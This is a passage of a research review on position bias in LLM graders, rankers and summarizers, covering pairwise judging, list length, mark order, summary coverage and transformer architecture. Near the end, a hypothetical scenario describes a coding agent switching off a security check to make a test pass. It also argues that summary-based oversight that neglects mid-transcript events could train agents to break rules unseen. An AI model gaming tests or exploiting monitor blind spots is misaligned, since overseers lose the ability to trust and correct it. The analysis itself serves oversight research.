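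Soumik argues that a prompt combining step-by-step analysis with a scoring guide makes verdicts more consistent between orders, though the study allows only a rough comparison of prompts with and without extra reasoning. The main evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4's ties after swapping fell from 33% to 12%. However, its ties in a single order also fell, from 24% to 4%, when it had to reason step by step. Swapping added about 9 percentage points of ties in both cases, so the reasoning probably made Claude less likely to declare ties in general rather than less sensitive to order. For the other four judges, ties after swapping stayed the same or rose slightly.

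The direction of the reversals does not support the prediction either. The table repeats the earlier calculation, which subtracts the number of wins the second answer lost from the number the first answer lost when both orders had to agree. A positive number suggests a preference for the first slot.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 30 |
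| GPT-4o | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | −8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 2 |

If reasoning removed an advantage of the second answer, the numbers should have risen, but they rose for only one judge and fell for three. This evidence is weak because the basic prompt also asked for some reasoning, and the scoring guide was present only when the judges saw both orders. RRM-7B reasons at length before its verdict and still has a very large position bias, but its results do not show which slot the bias favors.

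Reasoning is also a poor substitute for counting aloud, because a judge often restates the main points of the two answers as it reasons, which is more like rehearsing a list than being distracted from it. A better test would add unrelated text of various lengths after the second answer and, in some prompts, between the answers too. It would also show every pair in both orders.

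## Does the bias depend on how good the candidates are?

Some language models tend to choose the first of two good candidates and the second of two poor ones, whereas theories of fading memory predict the opposite. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between two answers. But even when two answers are equal in quality, the favored position can depend on whether both are excellent or both are bad.

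### Why fading memory should favour later options in a good set

Li and Epley predicted that when people see options one after another, later options gain in a good set and earlier ones gain in a poor set. As the memory of an early option fades, people become less sure how good it was, and their estimate moves towards the average for options of that kind. This makes a good option seem less good and a bad one less bad. Li and Epley reported five experiments in 2009 that supported the prediction.

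Older evidence shows the same pattern. In 1967 S. D. Koh played people pairs of musical excerpts, about six seconds apart, that other listeners had rated as equally pleasant. People preferred the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones.

It is less clear that forgetting causes the pattern. The pattern also appears with jingles that last about a second, but it is no stronger when the gap between them is four seconds than when it is half a second. If the first jingle lost influence because people were forgetting it, a longer gap should have made the effect larger. But people also show the pattern when they see two colour designs in succession, and not reliably when they see them side by side, which fits a memory explanation.

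Some people favour the first option whatever its quality. *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) found that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items shown in quick succession. In another experiment, the first option had an advantage even when the options were criminals. By contrast, Li and Epley's theory predicts an advantage for the first of two bad options, but not for the first of two good ones.

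### Résumés and paint colours

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested whether three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, show a similar dependence on quality. In one task, the models chose the better of two paint colours for a child's room. In the other, they chose the stronger of two job candidates from résumés that GPT-4o-mini had written for four professions. Each task had four tiers of quality. For GPT-4o-mini, the top colours were Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and the bottom ones were the near-black Onyx and Obsidian.

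The table shows how often each model chose the first option. It includes a later test of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, on colours only.

| Model and task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
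| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every row starts above 50% and ends below it, with the preference switching once from the first option to the second. The switch comes at different tiers, even for the same model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two tiers of colours but only in the top tier of résumés.

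These percentages rest on few examples. Each colour result comes from one pair, shown to the model 50 times in each order, so it could reflect something about those two colours other than their quality. The résumé results come from one pair per profession, combined with different names. Still, if each tier were equally likely to favour either slot by chance, a given row would show a single switch from first to second only 3 times in 16. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all seven rows, even though they are not fully independent.

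Names and gender also affected the choice between résumés. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, although Yin and colleagues picked names without obvious ethnic or social associations. In the top tier of candidates, where its position bias was weakest, it chose the first candidate 75.8% of the time when a woman came first and 33.6% when a man did. But position usually mattered more than gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured slot 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender and 92.8% when their genders differed.

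### A weight on the earlier option

A simple calculation can produce both Li and Epley's pattern and the models' pattern. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that people or models score each option as

score = weight × (quality − reference point)

The reference point is the quality of an average option, here 5 out of 10. The two options are equally good, and the later one has a weight of 1.

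| Weight of the earlier option | Two good options (quality 8) | Two poor options (quality 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Earlier 2.4, later 3.0: the later one wins | Earlier −2.4, later −3.0: the earlier one wins |
| 1.2 | Earlier 3.6, later 3.0: the earlier one wins | Earlier −3.6, later −3.0: the later one wins |

A weight below 1 moves the earlier option's score towards the average, as fading memory would. A weight above 1 exaggerates that option's strengths or faults, which produces the models' pattern. A fixed bonus for the first slot could not produce either pattern, because it would help the first option in both good and poor pairs.

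The earlier option's advantage in this calculation is (weight − 1) × (quality − reference point), so the bias should grow as the options get further from average. The models' results roughly agree with this. In four of the seven rows, the models choose the first option less often at every step down in quality, and each of the other three rows has one rise of 1 to 14 percentage points. But the calculation doesn't determine the reference point, and we have to set it differently for each model and task.

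Yin and colleagues suggest that models acquire an implicit reference point from their training data and judge each option against it. This could explain why quality matters, but it does not explain why the first option has the larger weight.

The memory account would predict the right direction if models encoded the first items on a list better, as people often do, because the first option would then have the larger weight. But this explanation is hard to believe for the colours. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of its two top colours 98% of the time, even though the whole question was one short sentence with the two colour names next to each other, and people recall lists of two words almost perfectly.

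### Is the models' pattern new?

Li and Epley reported in 2009 that position bias in people shifts with the quality of the candidates, but in the opposite direction from language models. Yin and colleagues overlook this finding when they write that the shift appears to be unique to language models and that they know of no report of it in people.

People can also show the same pattern as the models. Swedish students compared printed pairs such as "apple" and "pear", or "headache" and "stomach ache", by choosing a phrase such as "I like more than" or "I like less than" to go between them. They tended to favour the first of two attractive things and the second of two unattractive ones. Both words stayed on the page while the students answered, so forgetting probably didn't cause the pattern.

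The wording of the answers seems to matter more than the layout of the page. When students answered by marking an arrow pointing to the word they preferred, the pattern disappeared. One explanation is that "I like apples more than pears" makes apples the subject of the comparison, and the subject gets more attention. Its strengths or faults then count for more, which corresponds to a weight above 1.

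A grader has both candidates in its prompt, so its task is more like comparing words on a page than remembering songs. The models' pattern is therefore evidence against fading memory as the explanation, but not against every comparison with people. But the human explanation, that people attend more to the subject of the question, may not carry over, because the question about colours did not make either option the subject. Researchers could test it by keeping two answers in the same order and asking a grader either "Is A better than B?" or "Is B better than A?". If attention to the subject causes the effect, the second question should favour B when both answers are good and A when both are poor.

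### The preference for the middle

With three options, the models again favoured the first when quality was high and usually a later one when quality was low. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle option. The table shows the percentage of choices for the first, middle and last options.

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini, résumés | GPT-4o-mini, colours | Claude 3 Haiku, colours | Llama 3 8B, colours |
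|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90 / 9 / 1 | 81 / 16 / 3 | 61 / 32 / 7 | 60 / 16 / 24 |
| Second | 8 / 86 / 6 | 55 / 31 / 14 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 40 / 10 / 49 |
| Third | 2 / 92 / 6 | 3 / 83 / 14 | 4 / 28 / 68 | 21 / 24 / 55 |
| Bottom | 3 / 82 / 15 | 5 / 31 / 64 | 14 / 69 / 17 | 5 / 15 / 80 |

The weighting calculation cannot explain these results. If each of the three slots had a fixed weight, the slot with the smallest weight would win in every tier where all the options were below average, because faults there would count least. But GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle colour in the third tier and the last in the bottom tier, while Claude 3 Haiku did the reverse.

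The serial position curve predicts that the middle option loses among good options and gains among poor ones. This matches only some of the results in the table. GPT-4o-mini did favour the middle of three weaker résumés, but among the best résumés the last one did worst, with only 1% of choices, when the curve predicts that it should do well. Llama 3 8B avoided the middle colour in the top two tiers, as predicted, but in the bottom tier, where the middle colour should gain, it chose the last colour 80% of the time.

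Yin and colleagues also describe the preference for the middle as new in both people and models. However, in *Looking behaviour and preference for artworks*, Kreplin, Thoma and Rodway say earlier researchers had consistently found that people prefer items in central locations, which is called the "centre-stage effect". They studied the effect by asking 50 people to choose between three paintings arranged in a row. Those people were looking at a visual display, while a language model reads its options as a sequence of tokens, so the two effects may have different causes.

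### Breaking ties or changing preferences

A position bias does little harm if it only decides between options that the model rates as equally good. Yin and colleagues call this tie-breaking. They contrast it with distortion, in which the order makes a model choose an option that it would otherwise rate as worse.

To tell the two apart, they varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 a model almost always gives its most likely answer, and at temperature 1 its answers vary more. When comparing colours at temperature 0, each model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time in every tier. Each colour therefore won about half of its comparisons, which would happen whether the model had no colour preference or a weak one that position overrode.

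Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. If *a* comes first, its total of 5.2 beats 5.1. If *b* comes first, its total of 5.3 beats 5. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the first option, so its preference for *b* doesn't show in its choices.

They represent temperature 1 by adding a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's total. When *a* comes first, it wins if this number is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. When *b* comes first, it wins if the number is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time.

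| Order | Winner at temperature 0 | Share for *a* at temperature 1 | Share for *b* at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* first | *a* | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| *b* first | *b* | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Both orders combined | Each wins half | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The randomness reveals the preference for *b*. Yin and colleagues call a preference fragile if position hides it at temperature 0 but it appears at temperature 1. They call it robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and also leads at temperature 1.

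The models compared each pair of options 600 times at temperature 1. They had a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 pairs of colours and 5 of the 12 pairs of résumés. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. Llama 3 8B had the largest preferences, choosing one colour over another 65% to 35% and one résumé over another 66% to 34%. This is good evidence that position affects the models' choices even when they prefer one of the options.

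However, most of the hidden preferences were small. GPT-4o-mini chose Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow 56% of the time, so by the model's own standard the less preferred colour would be only slightly worse. The test also assumes that the choices made with extra randomness reflect the model's preferences between the options. The models replied with the name of a colour, so some of the difference could come from a tendency to write one name more readily than the other.

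*Utility Engineering* (2025) concludes instead that order effects reflect a model's indifference between options when it has to choose. If a model picks the first option in both orders, averaging the two answers gives each option 50%, which is how an indifferent model should score them. Statistical models of the language models' preferences predicted new choices markedly better when they used these averages. *Utility Engineering* also found that order effects were rarer in larger models.

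Averaging would improve predictions whether or not it distorted the model's preferences. If a model's true preference is 56% to 44%, recording it as 50% to 50% is a small error, while recording 100% for whichever option came first is a large one. The result for larger models is also consistent with Claude Sonnet 4's strong biases, because larger models may be nearly indifferent between the options in fewer pairs but still rely heavily on position for those pairs.

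For a grader, it matters more whether order makes it choose an answer that is worse by an outside standard. Ulusan and colleagues' formal proofs provide such a standard, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof less often when it came second. Even if the model used position only when it could not tell the proofs apart, the order still led it to choose flawed proofs. Using position to break ties is therefore harmless only if the answers really are about equally good.

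### Limits and consequences for graders

Yin and colleagues chose options of similar quality. They paired colours that each model did not consistently rank in the same order. Using such similar options makes a position bias easier to detect, but it exaggerates how often the bias would decide an ordinary comparison. It also doesn't show how large a difference in quality the bias can override. The models did choose colours from a higher tier more often than colours from the tier below, so position did not override every difference.

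The three main models are small and date from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same shift in the colour test, so the effect is not confined to small models. However, that model dates from 2025, and the test did not include résumés or written answers. When Mikhailov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare general answers, it rarely chose the same slot in both orders. Those answers usually differed more than two similar shades of paint do, and the judge could declare a tie. A model that has to choose between near-equals may therefore show a bias that seldom appears in normal grading.

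If the shift occurs in graders, it could explain some of the conflicting results on pairwise judging. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot when comparing general answers and the second when comparing summaries, as it would if it rated most of the answers good and most of the summaries poor. Researchers could test this by sorting the pairs by quality, separately for answers and summaries, and checking whether the favoured slot differs between good and poor pairs.

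The shift would also make an overall measurement of position bias misleading. GPT-4o-mini's first-slot share for colours averages 60% over the four tiers, which suggests a moderate preference, but the share ranges from 98% to 21%. The statistical model in *BayesJudge* gives each judge a single number for its preference between slots. Subtracting such a number would correct too little for good pairs and make the bias worse for poor ones. The number could also become outdated during reinforcement learning, because the responses should improve.

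Yin and colleagues propose using the bias to judge candidate quality. A strong preference for the first option would suggest that both candidates are good, and a strong preference for the second would suggest that both are poor. This would require separate calibration for each model and task. With GPT-4o-mini, a preference for the second option would correctly flag colours from the two lower tiers as poor, but it would also flag résumés from the second-best tier.

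## What happens when the list grows longer or the model has to summarize it?

As a list of candidates grows, its order tends to affect a model's choices more, but graders do not regularly neglect the middle, as the serial position curve predicts they would. Models neglect the middle more often when they write summaries, the task most like free recall.

### Ranking several answers at once

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o to rank six or seven answers from best to worst in a single reply. It tended to favour earlier answers slightly. On three sets of answers, the correlation between the gap in two answers' positions and the model's preference between them was 0.06 to 0.12. This correlation measures a trend from one end of the list to the other, so it would miss a U-shaped curve in which both ends gain equally.

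In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite bias. They had models write five versions of a text with increasing amounts of humour or persuasiveness. A Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 70 billion parameters, then ranked all five versions in one reply after seeing them in random order. If position had no effect, the version shown first would have ranked lowest about 20% of the time. Over all trials, Llama ranked it lowest 27% of the time and Qwen 52%. The rate varied from 4% to 73% across the 12 settings and was below 20% in five of them. Labroo and colleagues abandoned this method and compared the versions in pairs instead.

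The two results may have the same cause, because in both cases the models tended to begin their list with whatever they had read first. The judges in the second study listed the lowest-ranked version first, whereas GPT-4o listed the best answer first. People recalling short lists also tend to start with the first word. If this explanation is right, the bias comes from the order in which a model writes its ranking rather than from how it judges the answers' quality. Researchers could check by asking the same judge to rank the same answers once from best to worst and once from worst to best. The answer shown first should rank higher in the best-to-worst list than in the worst-to-best list.

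Neither study supports the prediction that the middle candidates in a good list lose, and the studies with fewer candidates don't support it either. In those studies, one judge picked the first of four images about half the time, and some models favoured the middle of three options.

### Longer lists

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 160 options, with the correct option equally likely to be anywhere in the list. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved steadily towards the beginning, across several datasets and model families. This also happened when the researchers reversed the numbering to give the first options the highest numbers, so a preference for low numbers was not the cause. Tests with long lists often need to separate the effect of position from the effect of the label in this way. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language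 Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for lists of up to 15 résumés labelled A to O.

The prediction that longer lists strengthen the effect is therefore partly right, but human recall suggested that the last options would gain most.

The shift may also exaggerate how much the bias itself grows. Suppose a model's correct choices fall halfway down the list on average, and its wrong choices fall 30% of the way down. If it is right 90% of the time, its average choice is 48% of the way down. If a longer list reduces its accuracy to 60%, the average moves to 42%, even though its mistakes are no more biased than before. Comparing only the wrong choices at each length would separate growth in the bias from the drop in accuracy.

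Rankings also become less stable on longer lists. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked a model to rank films for a user and measured how consistent its rankings were when the order of the films changed. The average consistency score fell from 0.67 with 10 films to 0.55 with 20, although a related measure of sensitivity improved slightly, from 0.22 to 0.18. Some of the fall may be due not to length itself but to longer lists usually containing more films of similar appeal.

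### Is there a limit on the number of candidates?

If graders had a small memory store, their accuracy should stay steady until the candidates filled it and then drop. The best available comparison shows no such drop between two answers and six. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with unanimous human judges 86.8% of the time when it ranked six answers at once. When Wang and colleagues gave it the same answers in pairs, its accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 87.3%, depending on the prompt and on how they read its verdict. The pairwise method had an advantage because the model saw each pair in both orders. Six answers contain far more than four or seven chunks, so this is good evidence against a limit of that size, but it covers only one model, and a limit could still appear on longer lists.

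Accuracy did fall in Wang, He and colleagues' *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for judges of research agents, which are systems that search for information and write reports. The researchers copied records of agents' work and planted one error in each copy, such as an invented source or a repeated search. The judge had to score the original above the flawed copy. Even the best judges did so in only 46% of pairs with a reasoning error, 55% with a tool-use error and 48% with an error in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a judge could score below 50%.

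In the best-of-N version, the original had to outscore all four to seven of its flawed copies. Accuracy was lower than for single pairs, especially when the judges assessed the full record of an agent's steps rather than its report. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of comparing several long records.

But accuracy would fall even for a judge with perfect memory, because there are more chances for a flawed copy to win. The Bradley–Terry formula has a simple extension to longer lists. If a judge prefers the good candidate to any one flawed candidate by odds of r to 1, it picks the good one from among n equally flawed candidates with probability

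r / (r + n)

| Accuracy with 1 flawed candidate | With 4 | With 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 80% | 50% | 36% |
| 95% | 83% | 73% |

The decline is smooth and involves no capacity limit. REFLECT's success criterion also compares scores given to individual candidates, so the judge doesn't have to keep track of several records at once. Its results are therefore no evidence of a capacity limit. To find one, researchers would have to measure accuracy at every list length and look for a point where it drops below the curve the formula predicts.

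The score expected by chance also changes with the length of the list, which can make a model look worse than it is. In the film study, the share of relevant films that the model placed in its top five fell from 72% with 10 films to 55% with 20. A random ranking would place 50% of them there with 10 films and 25% with 20, so the model's lead over chance grew from 22 to 30 percentage points.

### Even exposure with unstable preferences

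A ranker can give every position the same chance of success and still reverse its order of two candidates when the list is rearranged. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) showed this with lists of 15, 25 and 50 films or books. Three small models ranked each list in 20 different orders. The researchers took the rankings from the probabilities that the models assigned to the candidates' labels, which removed randomness in word choice, so any differences between rankings of the same list came from the order of the candidates.

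Without any correction, Llama 3.2 3B put films from late in the list into its top five more often than early ones at all three list lengths. *Overwhelmed by Choice* reported the opposite bias, so longer lists do not always favor the same end of the list.

A correction method called STELLA largely evened out the differences between positions. It first measures how a model's top choice depends on the relevant film's position in the list, then uses this to adjust the model's later choices. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films. The last column shows the share of film pairs that two rankings put in the same order, converted from a correlation between the rankings. Chance would give 50%.

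| Method | Lists with a relevant film in the top five | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.6% | 82% |
| STELLA | 59.2% | 56% |

With STELLA, the model found relevant films slightly more often, but when the same films were listed in different orders, its rankings were barely more alike than random ones. This is probably because STELLA learns only from the model's top choice in each order, which gives little information about how the other 24 films compare.

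Bito and colleagues also measured how much the preference between two films changed when the films moved between the beginning, middle and end of the list. If film X beat film Y in every order that put X near the end and Y near the start, but in only 40% of orders with the positions reversed, the instability would be 0.6. The uncorrected models averaged 0.39 to 0.54, and STELLA raised this to between 0.83 and 0.89. These figures are high because each combination of regions occurs in only about two of the 20 orders. By a rough calculation, a random ranker would score a little above 0.9. Moving two films also changes the films around them, so the measure reflects neighbours as well as position.

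Equal win rates across slots are therefore even weaker evidence of a grader's consistency on long lists than on pairs.

### A list of marks

Even when the only list in a grading prompt is the list of possible marks, its order can affect the judge's choice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open models that read a single answer and picked a mark from 1 to 5, where each mark had a short description. The researchers listed the marks in ten orders, with every mark appearing twice in each position, so a judge that considered only the content would pick each position 20% of the time. The table shows the results for summaries of news articles.

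| Judge | First place | Average of the middle three | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 19.6% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 18.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 19.0% | 31.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B have a shallow U-shaped curve, as the serial position curve from human list memory would predict. The two judges with the strongest biases don't have this shape. GPT-OSS-20B favours the first mark and Gemma-3-27B favours the last, and for both judges the middle falls between the two ends.

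The bias did not grow steadily with the number of marks either. The bias score runs from 0, when a judge picks every place equally often, to 1, when it always picks the same place. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.17 with two marks, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine. Five of the six judges were more biased with two marks than with five, which is hard to explain by limited memory. Five of the six were more biased with nine marks than with five, but the nine-mark test used only two of the four datasets. On those two, Gemma-3-27B already scored about 0.15 with five marks, so the extra marks account for only part of the increase from 0.11 to 0.22.

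The order of the marks can also change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt by their marks, once with the usual order of marks and once with an average over the ten orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. A developer who uses these marks for best-of-N selection would often keep a different answer depending on which method they used.

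Not all of these changes come from a preference for a position in the list, and some are probably broken ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position preference, yet its top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. With one fixed order, a judge that scores in whole numbers will often give two answers the same mark, say 4 each. Averaging over ten orders might turn these marks into 4.1 and 3.9, which breaks the tie.

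When judges scored an answer on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 on the five-point scale.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce position bias. When GPT-OSS-20B graded stories, a statistical measure of the bias fell from 151 to 43 as reasoning effort rose from low to medium, but rose to 58 at high effort. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that models with extended reasoning were nearly immune to position bias on multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents. Across five languages and models with up to trillions of parameters, the bias remained noticeable mainly in smaller models and in languages other than English. Reasoning may remove less of the bias from grading because multiple-choice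 questions have a correct answer that a model can work out, while the difference between a 3 and a 4 for a story is often a matter of taste.

### What reaches a summary

A model that summarizes a long text has to select what to reproduce and can choose the order, much as people do in free recall. If summaries follow the serial position curve, they should draw more on the beginning and end of the source than on the middle.

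News articles put the most important facts first, and reports often end with their conclusions, so a good summary should use those parts more. A summary that favors the beginning or end is therefore not necessarily biased. Researchers can separate the effects of position and importance by comparing the model's summary with one written by a person, or by rearranging documents that have no natural order.

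*ARC* (2025) made the first kind of comparison. For each summary, the researchers found the source sentences that best matched its wording and recorded their positions. All the models drew most on the beginning and the end, especially in long Canadian legal cases. The human summaries of those cases did not consistently draw more on any one part of the source, which is good evidence that the models neglected relevant material in the middle. In another collection, DRI, the human summaries were closer to the models' pattern, so much of the U-shape there may reflect where the important material was. Because conclusions repeat earlier points, the matching method could trace a point to the conclusion when the model took it from the middle. But the same error would affect the human summaries, so it does not easily explain the difference between human and model summaries of the legal cases.

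Results from sets of documents are more varied. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) found that GPT-4o covered documents at the beginning best and Llama 3.1 covered those at the end best, while GPT-3.5 and Claude tended to neglect the middle slightly. GPT-4o also favoured earlier answers when ranking, and the small Llama model favoured later films, so a model's position preferences might carry over between tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because the Llama models were different versions and Llama 3.3 favoured the first answer when comparing pairs.

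The order of documents can also affect whose views a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which ordering tweets by dialect could make summaries favour whichever group came first. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that many models ignore material from the middle of the source, which in a parliamentary debate could mean omitting the people who spoke halfway through.

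In these studies, coverage usually means how much of the important content from each part of the source appears in the summary. It is better for comparing positions than models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) checked summaries of several videos against the facts in human-written summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes scored poorly although its summaries read well, apparently because they were shorter and less detailed. But the same rule applied to every video, so a difference in coverage between the first and fourth videos would still indicate an order effect.

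### Is this like human recall?

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found a pattern that resembles both primacy and recency. At each turn of a conversation, a simulated user gave a model new documents, and the model wrote a summary with citations. After two turns, it cited documents from both turns about equally. In conversations of three to eight turns, it cited documents from the first and last turns more often than those from the middle turns.

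Repetition could explain part of the first turn's advantage. By the eighth turn, a document from the first turn may have appeared in seven earlier drafts, all still in the conversation, while a document from the seventh turn can have appeared in only one. People similarly rehearse the first words on a list more than the others. To test this explanation, researchers could delete the earlier drafts and see whether the advantage shrinks.

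In free recall, people leave out words because they can't retrieve them, but a summary has to leave things out to be short. A model might therefore omit a document that it could describe well if asked. Researchers could test this by following each summary with a direct question about the missing material. A correct answer would show that the model could retrieve the material but didn't select it for the summary.

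A summary can include an item but describe it inaccurately. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that invented or unsupported statements cluster towards the end of long summaries. This effect depends on position in the summary rather than in the source, but the two coincide if the summary follows the source's order. Material from the end of the source may then be well covered but inaccurately described. The serial position curve does not predict this combination, since people recall the last items of a list best.

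### A summary of agent transcripts

Suppose a company runs 60 coding agents and has a language model summarize their transcripts every evening for a human supervisor. One day, the agent in transcript 31 switches off a security check to make a test pass, and the summary does not mention it. The supervisor reads only the summary, so nobody investigates.

If the summarizer mentions an incident 90% of the time at either end of the file but only 60% of the time in the middle, it misses incidents in the middle four times as often. A fixed order, such as listing the agents alphabetically, makes this worse because the same agents are in the middle every evening and receive less scrutiny than the others.

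The omission alone doesn't show that position was the cause, because the model may have considered the incident unimportant. The company could find out by moving the transcript to different places in the file, producing 100 summaries for each place, and also asking directly whether any agent had switched off a security check. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Place of the transcript | Summaries that mention the incident | Correct answers to the direct question |
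|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 99 |
| Middle | 60 | 98 |
| Last | 90 | 99 |

Here the model can find the incident in any position but is less likely to include it in a summary when it appears in the middle. If the numbers in the last column also fell for middle positions, the model would be failing to retrieve the incident, which would be closer to human forgetting. If the summaries mentioned it 60 times in every position, the omissions would be due to how the model ranks importance. Direct questions are useful for both diagnosis and oversight, but only for problems the supervisor thinks to ask about.

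Long individual transcripts create a similar problem. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 detected 37% of the planted reasoning errors when it scored an agent's whole record, but 56% when it scored only the altered step, with the earlier steps as context. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 24% and 55%. These results show that errors are easier to miss in a long record, but the benchmark does not report whether errors in the middle were the hardest to detect.

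An agent influences when things happen within its transcript, though it cannot choose where the transcript appears in the file. If a developer rewarded agents according to summaries that underreported the middle of each transcript, agents that broke rules halfway through a task would lose less reward than agents that broke them at the beginning or end. Training could then favour rule-breaking in the middle, even if no agent had planned to hide it.

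## Do architecture and training explain the bias better than memory does?

Architecture and training explain position bias in graders better than memory does, because both can produce an order effect between two short answers that are still in the prompt. But neither can yet predict which slot a particular grader will favour. The architectural theories predict how strongly each part of a prompt influences the model's final state, but a grader does not always prefer the answer with more influence.

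### Why stacked attention favours early tokens

Masked attention has a built-in bias towards early tokens only when a model has at least two layers. If a model has not yet learned what to attend to, the last token in a prompt of four gives each token a weight of 1/4 in the first layer. After that layer, each token carries information from the tokens before it. In the second layer, information from token 1 can therefore reach the last token through any of the four tokens, while information from token 3 can pass only through tokens 3 and 4.

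Transformers are models built from layers of attention. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out that as the number of layers grows, the share of the last token's information that comes from the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text, provided the model's weights stay within fixed limits. At each layer, a token draws on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token draws only on itself. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so every later token takes in some of the first token's information at each layer, and with enough layers this makes up almost all of the information it holds.

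This result may help explain attention sinks, early tokens that receive much of the attention weight whatever their content. Some models let every token in a prompt attend to a whole block of opening tokens. For these models, the theory predicts that the influence will spread over the block, and Wu and colleagues cite experiments that found sinks on all of its tokens.

But the theory predicts too strong a bias toward early tokens. In trained models, the latest tokens also have a lot of influence, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem.

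### How residual connections restore the end

The missing part was the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. A token's own vector can therefore pass through the whole model without being averaged with others. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, represents one layer of an untrained model by the matrix

N = (1 − α)I + αM

Here M is the attention matrix, in which token i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and each earlier token. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and α is the share of the result that comes from attention. For a model with H layers, the last row of N^H gives each token's influence on the last token.

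In a model with four tokens and two layers that uses attention alone (α = 1), the last token puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the four tokens, and those tokens put weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 on token 1. Token 1's influence is 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 0.52. With α = 0.5, a quarter of the information skips attention in both layers, half goes through attention once and a quarter goes through it twice. Token 1's influence falls to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.52, or 0.26, while the last token's is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.06, or 0.39.

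The table adds two deeper models. Its headings treat each part of a pairwise prompt as a single token.

| Layers and attention share | Question | Answer A | Answer B | Request for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention alone | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 layers, α = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 layers, α = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 8 layers, α = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

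Residual connections restore the influence of the end, but in a deep model only if attention contributes a small share at each layer. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls until the second-to-last token and then jumps at the last one, so it is lowest near the end, whereas the U-shaped curve of human recall is lowest in the middle. In a grading prompt, the last token usually belongs to the instructions or formatting, so the jump would not help the second answer. In every row of the table, answer A has more influence than answer B.

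### Do real models have this profile?

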